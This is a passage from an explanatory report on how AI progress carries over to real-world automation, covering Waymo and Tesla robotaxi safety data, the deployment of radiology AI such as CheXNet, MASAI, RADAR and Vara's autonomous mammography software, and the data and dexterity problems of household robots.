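The cars have improved most at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rarely rear-ended other vehicles, so in most of the 88 crashes the other driver probably hit the Waymo.

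The IIHS study is the more independent check. Its researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

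The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, and a more lenient judgement would have made Waymo look better. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because people fail to report many crashes that they should, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash that met their standard.

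Critics also object to the comparison with an average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A careful taxi driver would be harder to beat, but there is no public mileage data for calculating a careful driver's crash rate. Human drivers also have older cars on average, but that explains little of the difference. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent models.

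Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen as much as crashes that injure someone.

Two gaps are harder to close. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts worry the results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also accepts that its cars haven't driven enough miles to compare death rates. Its record includes a death in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

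There is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. But the service uses remote agents and runs on roads the company chose, so the injury figures don't measure how well the software would drive alone on an unfamiliar road. They also leave out harms that don't involve a crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine during a power cut.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

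Tesla has tried to do without lidar and detailed city maps, relying on cameras instead. Musk argues that cameras should be enough because people drive using their eyes, and that conflicting readings from different kinds of sensor can confuse the software. If Tesla is right, its cars will be cheaper and could work in a new city without much preparation.

But when Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it adopted much of Waymo's approach. The cars stayed within a set area, and all of them carried an employee until January 2026, when Tesla began running some without one. Tesla's remote staff can do more than Waymo's. Tesla told Markey they can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

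In September 2026 Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In an ordinary Tesla, an employee can take over if the software makes too many mistakes. Nobody inside a Cybercab can do that, so Tesla's software and remote help have to work without a backup driver.

Outsiders can't yet compare the two companies' safety properly. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. In January, Brooks dismissed Tesla's service as a facade, but that was before the Cybercab. Even good data would not show whether lidar caused any difference in safety, since the companies also differ in maps, training methods and years of driverless experience.

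China also has large driverless taxi services. Baidu said its Apollo Go taxis passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide operate in several cities. Like Waymo, these companies use lidar and limit their service areas. Several companies chose this approach independently, which suggests that it solves a real problem.

### What general AI progress contributed

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public two years before ChatGPT appeared, so large language models weren't what first made driverless taxis possible. But advances in AI methods did help. Waymo's software depends on neural networks, and researchers developed many of the techniques behind them for other tasks, such as recognising photographs and translating text.

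In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move. As with language models, the error fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. This suggests that the approach behind general AI progress also works for driving. But the models still needed a large amount of driving data, which AI progress in other areas, such as chatbots getting better at mathematics, doesn't provide.

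Other work builds directly on general models. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues adapted Google's Gemini to take in camera images and write a path for the car as text. The model did well on public driving benchmarks, and extra training on Waymo's own data improved it further. But it could process only a few images at a time, could not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

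Waymo has since described a design that combines the two approaches. One part quickly processes data from all the sensors, while a slower model based on Gemini interprets unusual scenes. If a car is burning ahead, the sensors may show enough room to drive past, but the Gemini-based model can recognise a reason to take another route. Common sense of this kind could reduce the number of rare situations that the cars can't handle.

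General models can also generate rare situations for testing. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive worlds. Genie 3 learned from a wide variety of videos, so the simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers still had to train the simulator to produce realistic lidar data. Simulated scenes are useful for testing only if the things in them move roughly as they would in reality.

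No company has published a real-road comparison of two driving systems that differ only in whether they had general pretraining, which is what it would take to separate the contribution of general AI from that of driving-specific engineering. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, comes closest, but it tests only the effect of reasoning. A model trained to reason before choosing a path planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only produced paths. This gain is useful but small for a field in which cars may need to become hundreds of times as reliable, and Nvidia had to create examples of reasoning about driving to achieve it.

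Waymo grew from one metropolitan area in 2020 to 14 cities in 2026, while general AI was improving very fast. But it also raised billions of dollars, won new permits and developed cheaper hardware, so the timing doesn't show how much general AI contributed. How often the cars need remote help might be a better measure of the software's ability. In California, this stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles between the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters is a short period, and the cars may have been driving in harder places by the end of it. Forecasters would learn much more from several more years of this figure, together with a record of when Waymo adopted each new general model, than from the number of cities.

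## Radiology: why accurate image reading did not replace radiologists

By 2017, a year after Hinton's forecast, researchers had a program that seemed to read one common kind of X-ray better than radiologists do. Yet Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that US radiology had record vacancy rates in 2025. Mousa gives three reasons: the software does worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let it work alone, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

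### What CheXNet's score measured

CheXNet was a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on nearly 100,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the diagnoses attached to these images from radiologists' written reports.

For the test, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labelled 420 other images from the same collection. The researchers had no independent record of who had pneumonia, so they treated each reader's answers as the truth in turn and measured how well the others matched them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that were right with the share of pneumonia cases the reader caught. A perfect match scores 1. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, a difference just large enough to be statistically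 significant.

Both scores are low. If two readers each diagnosed pneumonia on 100 images, and 43 or 44 of those images were the same, the F1 score would be about 0.435. Pneumonia can look like many other conditions on an X-ray, so doctors often disagree about it. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than a typical radiologist agreed with the other readers, but this does not show that it was right more often. The other readers included CheXNet, so a radiologist lost points for disagreeing with it. One of the four radiologists still scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

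The readers saw only a front view of the chest and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. A radiologist at work can look at a side view, compare the current X-ray with last year's and ask whether the patient has a fever, but CheXNet couldn't use any of this information.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

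| Where the training images came from | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Each also scored lower in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

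The network trained on images from both hospitals had a much higher AUC on a mixed set of new images from NIH and Mount Sinai (0.931) than on either hospital's images separately. The mixed score overstated how well it recognised pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ignored the patients' lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get 0.861.

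A network can easily learn this shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the label marking the left or right side of the body. The researchers also built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Training on these sets raised the network's score on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

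The shortcut is useless to a hospital that buys the software, because all its patients are at the same hospital. Training on images from several hospitals may still help. Of the three networks, the one trained on images from both hospitals scored best in Indiana, though with so few cases this is weak evidence.

Accuracy can also fall within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second group from the same institution that included patients from almost a year later.

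Developers often don't test for these problems. According to Mousa, 38% of the models whose developers gave the number of test sites in 2024 were tested on data from a single hospital. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at other hospitals. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, because the metal makes bright streaks on the scan.

### What happens when doctors use the software

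Most hospitals use AI as an assistant, so the result also depends on how doctors respond to it. An earlier generation of software for mammograms (breast X-rays) helped radiologists in trials during the 1990s but worked poorly in clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

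Radiologists may have relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% on the same films without it. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed. Many doctors apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the film was clear. People who get bored supervising a self-driving car trust it in much the same way.

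Modern software has done much better in a randomised trial. The MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, with the software's marks available.

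| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers could have been slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, there should have been more interval cancers with AI. There were slightly fewer, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

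The trial is strong evidence that AI can safely take over much of the second reading in a programme like Sweden's. It used one AI system and one maker's mammography machines, so it doesn't show how the software would perform on different equipment.

### How general-purpose models do on radiology cases

CheXNet and the Swedish software were each built for one task. General-purpose models are a better test of the general-factor model, because their developers mainly wanted them to be good at things other than radiology.

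*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on 50 difficult cases in August 2025. For each case, the model had to name the single most specific diagnosis from an image. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%.

The gap narrowed quickly. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a November 2025 update by the same research group, reported that Google's next model scored 51% on the same cases, up from 29%. That is a gain of about 0.9 in log-odds, and fewer than two more gains of that size would bring a model level with the radiologists.

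By 2026 the best models had almost reached radiologists' accuracy on a second version of the test, with 200 cases. But this version also asked for a confidence rating and allowed the answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A reader who confidently answers 100 cases and gets 60 right would have a net score of 20, because the 40 mistakes cancel 40 of the correct answers. An equally confident reader who declines 40 of the cases and gets 50 right and 10 wrong would score 40, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

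On this measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The model's raw accuracy was nearly equal to the radiologists', so most of their lead probably came from recognising when they might be wrong. That ability is important in a hospital because software that can identify the cases it might get wrong can pass them to a doctor.

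The rapid rise in accuracy is good evidence that general progress carries over to difficult images, but it isn't conclusive, because the developers may also have added more medical images to their training data. The original cases were also more clear-cut than ordinary work. Each had one diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone, and the reader already knew something was wrong. A working radiologist must search hundreds of slices of a scan that may well be normal.

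Other tests are less favourable to general-purpose models, but they are also weaker evidence. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that no general-purpose model passed an image test in the style of the UK radiologists' fellowship exam. The radiology company behind the report, Harrison.ai, sells a specialised model, and it acknowledges in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that it has not released the exam images, so outsiders can't check the result. For *ClinEdge* (2026), medical experts graded seven AI products on 32 real but unusual cases, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology, and identified 18 recurring kinds of failure. A small set of unusual cases can show how models fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary practice.

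AI has made faster progress on diagnosis as a whole. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that imitates a panel of doctors working through a case step by step. In Microsoft's October 2026 study, the system questioned simulated patients and ordered tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. But those physicians were not radiologists, and matching a disease to test results is a different task from finding a faint shadow on an image.

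### Covering everything in the image

Most AI tools look for only one finding in one kind of image, so a program that checks for lung nodules won't flag a broken rib in the same scan. The FDA has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US imaging. Mousa estimates that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of tools to cover a modest part of a day's work.

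Combining many narrow tools also multiplies their false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 146 detectors on every abdominal scan, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, about 77% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm, and a radiologist will have to check each alarm.

*RADAR*, a model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital, has greatly reduced the coverage problem for the abdomen. It looks for 146 findings in 18 abdominal organs and other structures. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image. They paired parts of each scan with the matching passages in the radiologist's report, so no doctor had to mark the images by hand.

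According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), RADAR, a general-purpose medical imaging AI, outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on average on scans from 300 patients, and the other three, all senior, did only slightly better. With RADAR's assistance, the radiologists found about 10% more of the abnormalities and spent 30.7% less time on each case. Narrow coverage is therefore a much weaker argument against automation than it was a few years ago.

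Finding a tumour is not enough, because treatment depends on its type. *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested RADAR on scans from 517 patients with known liver tumours at a different hospital. When the highest-scoring tumour type was taken as its diagnosis, RADAR was right 54.4% of the time. It classed 31% of the cancers as haemangiomas, which are benign. A doctor who accepted such a misdiagnosis might delay the patient's treatment.

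Yamagishi and colleagues used RADAR for a task its developers had not designed it to do. It scores the presence of each finding separately, so its scores for two kinds of tumour aren't on a common scale. The researchers then kept RADAR's image features unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of them, using images taken at four stages as a contrast dye moved through the liver. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the share of cancers classed as haemangiomas fell to 1%. RADAR's features already contained most of the information needed, but somebody still had to identify the problem and collect labelled scans to fix it.

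The same study suggests that specialised data is important. It also tested Merlin, another broad CT model, which had beaten similar automated tools according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). Merlin had trained on about 15,000 scans, compared with RADAR's 400,000, and reached only 60.9% after the same adaptation. The models differ in other ways too, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

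### How much of the job is reading

Even perfect reading software would do only part of a radiologist's work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on such tasks as supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a requested scan was the right one. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, the same radiologist could handle more patients:

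> relative workload per radiologist = 1 ÷ (1 − share of working time saved)

If 36% of the time is saved, demand for imaging would have to grow by about 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). The table shows how the result changes with the share of time a radiologist spends reading. The last column uses the 30.7% saving from the RADAR study instead of full automation.

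| Share of working time spent reading | Workload if AI does all the reading | Workload if AI cuts reading time by 30.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.56 times | 1.12 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.23 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.38 times |

The 36% figure is old and probably too low for many radiologists today. One reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes 90% of their time, full automation leaves work for only one in ten of them unless demand grows enormously. But an assistant that speeds up reading by about a third makes a modest difference even to them.

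The calculation also assumes that all other work grows with the number of scans, but teaching and staff meetings don't. If these take up 20% of a hospital radiologist's time and reading takes 36%, fully automating reading would let the radiologist handle 1.82 times as many scans.

Demand for imaging has absorbed a productivity gain of this size before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and Vancouver General Hospital found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT within a year. The typical wait for an X-ray report on patients sent home from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more imaging at each visit, and US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result.

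Demand for scans may not grow enough to offset productivity gains again. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a US research body that studies radiology, projected in 2025 that population growth and ageing would raise imaging by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. If demand rose by 27% and AI made each radiologist 1.56 times as productive, the country would need about a fifth fewer radiologists. The projection doesn't include any extra scans that doctors would order because results had become cheaper and faster, and nobody knows how many there would be.

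So far, there is no sign that demand for radiologists is falling. The Neiman Institute counted 37,482 radiologists treating US Medicare patients in 2023. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015, or about 9% higher after adjusting for the roughly 36% rise in consumer prices. These figures are weak evidence about what AI could do, because few hospitals have tried letting it work alone.

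### Approval, liability and payment

The FDA holds software that works alone to a higher standard than software that assists a doctor. Makers of assistive tools usually have to show that their product performs as well as one already on the market. Makers of autonomous tools also have to show that their product will reject images it can't handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unusual scanner. The FDA is stricter because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

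IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools the FDA has allowed. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it needs two sharp photographs of the back of the eye. If the photographs aren't good enough, the software has to refer the patient to an eye specialist. It can work without a human because its developer limited which patients and images it handles, much as Waymo limits where its taxis drive.

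Insurance is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. Mousa quotes standard contract wording that limits coverage to readings a doctor has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR gets around this by promising to cover a clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake when used as instructed.

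Someone also has to pay for the software. From 2001 until 2018, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with the older detection software. Adoption was very high, although large studies found little or no benefit. How widely hospitals use a tool is a poor guide to how well it works.

A defender of the general-factor model can plausibly argue that these obstacles would shrink if the software were clearly safer than doctors, because insurers would want to cover it and hospitals would press regulators to approve it. But insurers would need a record of how the software performs with nobody checking it, not just a higher benchmark score, and hospitals can't easily build that record until they are allowed to use the software unchecked.

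### The dispute over replacing radiologists now

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. In March 2026 he told a panel that AI could replace "a great deal" of radiologists. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he was ready to start replacing them in some circumstances once the rules allowed it. He noted that AI was increasingly reading mammograms and X-rays, while growing demand was making radiologists more expensive.

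Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, replied that technology should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Katz has a budget to balance and his critics represent or manage the people he might replace.

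Katz has a reasonable case for mammograms, because screening mainly involves answering one question from a standard set of images. But MASAI doesn't directly support him. Radiologists in the trial still read every mammogram at least once, and their workload fell because most mammograms no longer got a second reading. US clinics normally use only one reader, so Katz would have to remove the only radiologist who looks at the image.

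In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The mark lets Vara sell the software in the European Union, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as a first for breast screening. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

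Software could greatly reduce the number of readings because about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and, in European programmes, two radiologists read each one. A programme that screens 100,000 women therefore needs 200,000 readings. If the software cleared half of the mammograms by itself, 100,000 readings would remain if two radiologists read each of the others, or 50,000 if only one did. The programme would still need radiologists for the suspicious cases, which take the most thought.

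Vara says its algorithm's accuracy was not the main obstacle. The company had to show that it would notice if the software got worse on a new machine or a different group of patients, and meet the EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI. Its monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and rate of recalls for further tests. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every image. This monitoring directly addresses the problem Zech and colleagues found, although cancers that nobody detects won't show up in the daily figures.

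The fallback also depends on radiologists keeping up their skills. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). When they worked without AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using it. The study was observational and concerned a different skill, but radiologists who rarely see a normal mammogram could similarly lose some of their ability.

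Vara's approval shows that regulators consider the software safe enough to sell. Whether it is as safe as double reading depends on how many women develop an interval cancer after it clears their mammograms. In MASAI's standard group, 1.76 per 1,000 women overall developed one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 175,000 women in each group to rule out a rise of one fifth in that rate, more than three times as many as MASAI had. Vara's software already handles over 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so recruiting enough women is feasible, but researchers would have to wait about two years for the next screening. Vara does not expect programmes to start using the autonomous mode immediately.

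In the United States, regulators have moved more cautiously with software that drafts reports for a radiologist to check and sign. The FDA has given some of these programs its "breakthrough device" designation, which gives a company faster access to reviewers but doesn't allow it to sell the product. Harrison.ai cites a 2026 study in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged drafts from four AI systems for 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the drafts from Harrison.ai's model and between 16% and 57% of those from the others. Even with the best drafts, a radiologist has to look at every image to find the quarter that are unacceptable, so the software can save much more typing than reading.

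## Household robots: touch, dexterity and missing training data

Unlike software that reads scans, a household robot has to handle objects. Posa (2025) judged in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity. Toddlers develop that dexterity through years of handling things, and the text and pictures used to train most AI models don't provide that experience.

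### How a robot picks up a glass

A robot lifting an unfamiliar glass of water from a cluttered table first has to work out where the glass is and how it is tilted. That takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so a robot arm needs at least six joints to reach an object from any angle. In Rodriguez's interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that even two cameras don't give a robot an accurate map of its surroundings. Glass makes this harder because the cameras see through it. A small error can make the robot's hand hit the glass and break it.

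The robot then has to choose a grasp. If each joint can take ten positions, an arm with six joints has a million possible poses, and a hand with 20 joints has 10²⁰. Goldberg thinks this helps explain why robots lag behind chatbots, since a sentence is only a string of words. The argument is weak by itself, because there are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word strings from a vocabulary of 20,000. Language models cope with that number because they were trained on so many examples.

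Objects also move when the robot touches them. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away from the finger. Which way it turns depends on tiny bumps underneath it, and Goldberg argues that no sensor or model could predict the movement exactly. People get around this by curling their fingers around the pencil so it can't escape, and then closing them. Roboticists call this caging. It works for robots too, but the fingers need space around the object, which a full cupboard may not have.

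Once the fingers make contact, they have to press with the right force. For two fingers gripping from opposite sides:

> minimum force from each finger = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

The coefficient of friction measures how well a robot's fingers grip a surface. A full glass might weigh 4 newtons. If two fingers hold it from opposite sides with a coefficient of 0.5, each has to press with at least 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each has to press with at least 10 newtons. A robot that presses too gently will drop the glass, and one that presses too hard may crack it. The robot can't be sure how heavy or slippery the glass is until it tries to lift it.

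Finally, the robot has to notice if the glass starts to slip, and tighten its grip. People feel this in their fingertips and respond without thinking. A robot that relies on cameras has to see the glass move first. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel puts the reaction time of one leading robot model in 2025 at about a tenth of a second. A dropped glass falls 5 centimetres in that time.

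Tools add another difficulty. A robot spreading peanut butter touches only the handle of the knife but has to control how hard the blade presses on the bread. Cloth, bags and raw chicken are harder to handle than a glass because they change shape.

### Why text and video are not enough

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody writes down how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that everyone already knows how to do this but can't really put it into words.

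A video shows how a person's arm moves, but not how hard the hand presses or what commands a robot's motors would need to do the same. To learn directly from examples, a robot needs video paired with motor commands, and the internet has almost none.

*Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. As of August 2025, the largest reported dataset collected by remotely controlling robots contained about one year of data. Adding one year of data per year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up. But they would take only about 17 years if the dataset doubled every year, and five if it grew tenfold every year.

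Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel that the company's data were 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on both text and images. Goldberg's estimate of the gap is at least 1,000 times as large, partly because there is no good unit for comparing a paragraph with a minute of robot movement. Levine said that nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs, so neither estimate helps much in predicting when one will be built.

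Variety matters as well as quantity. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from robots that have sorted more than 100 million packages. This is far more than the one-year dataset, but a robot can't learn to make a bed from data on sorting packages.

### Ways of filling the gap

Roboticists have several ways to get more data, and most leave out something a robot needs.

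| Source of data | Includes motor commands? | Includes real contact forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Yes | Rarely |
| Hand-held grippers | No, but it includes the gripper's path | Rarely |
| Simulation | Yes | No, only calculated ones |
| Video of people | No | No |
| Robots at work | Yes | Only if the robot has force sensors |

In teleoperation, a person typically moves a copy of the robot's arm and the robot follows, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The person repeats a short task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes a list of this method's weaknesses from Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust AI. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching, has little control over individual fingers, and works to a precision of about one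 to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but a robot can't learn delicate touch from these recordings because the operator couldn't use it while making them.

The equipment has become much cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a robot-learning researcher, puts the price of a complete four-armed kit at just over $30,000, about what one research arm used to cost. People can also collect data in any kitchen by doing chores with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera. The researcher used to favour hand-designed planning methods but now expects data to solve robotics eventually, though not data from human demonstrations alone.

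Robots can run millions of trials in simulation without breaking anything, and this works well for walking, flying and backflips. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because it depends on tiny changes in shape and friction. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This may help explain why humanoids capable of backflips often struggle to pick up a glass of water, as speakers warned at a conference organised by Fortune (2025). Levine adds that a robot can rehearse in a simulator but must get new information about the world from the world itself.

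There is far more video of people. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Tesla has asked workers to wear five cameras while they do simple tasks, which gives a better view of their hands but doesn't measure force. Daniela Rus's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records volunteers' fingertip pressure and muscle movements as they cook, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. This supplies some of the missing data, but only from people willing to wear the sensors.

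Robots can also learn while they work. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, a person helps, and the company keeps the data. Levine thinks this approach suits housework better than driving because many household mistakes are easy to correct. Parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, but not learn to drive alone. Levine argued on the podcast Automated that collecting real-world data is more practical than many researchers had assumed.

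Getting started is difficult because few people want a household robot that can't yet do the chores. Most factory robots don't help, since they repeat the same movements all day. Goldberg therefore recommends starting with narrow jobs, such as sorting packages, and combining machine learning with conventional engineering. Levine and Goldberg both have companies built around the approach they recommend.

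Roboticists still disagree about how much progress more data will bring. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents both sides of a debate held that May. Russ Tedrake of MIT described a robot that learned to core and slice apples and began recovering from mistakes without being programmed to. Aude Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, replied that real-world data are scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly.

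### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued that companies were collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing.

He began with the great successes of machine learning. Speech recognition software learns from sound that engineers have already split into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone research into what listeners need to hear. Image recognition and language models also depend on carefully prepared inputs. Engineers have long known how to record and transmit sound and pictures, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

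Touch also carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The demonstration shows how much people rely on touch, but a machine may not have to. One reader replied to Brooks that a person who suddenly loses her sense of touch had learned to depend on it, whereas software can learn the task from other information from the start. Another mentioned a woman born without one who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was still far from what factory work or nursing requires.

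Robots soon provided stronger evidence against Brooks. In his essay, he had cited 15 everyday tasks that Holson designed. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence's robots unexpectedly completed 11 of them using only cameras. Through a camera near its fingers, the robot could see its rubber fingertips bend or the knife squash the bread, and could judge the force from that. Most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new demonstrations.

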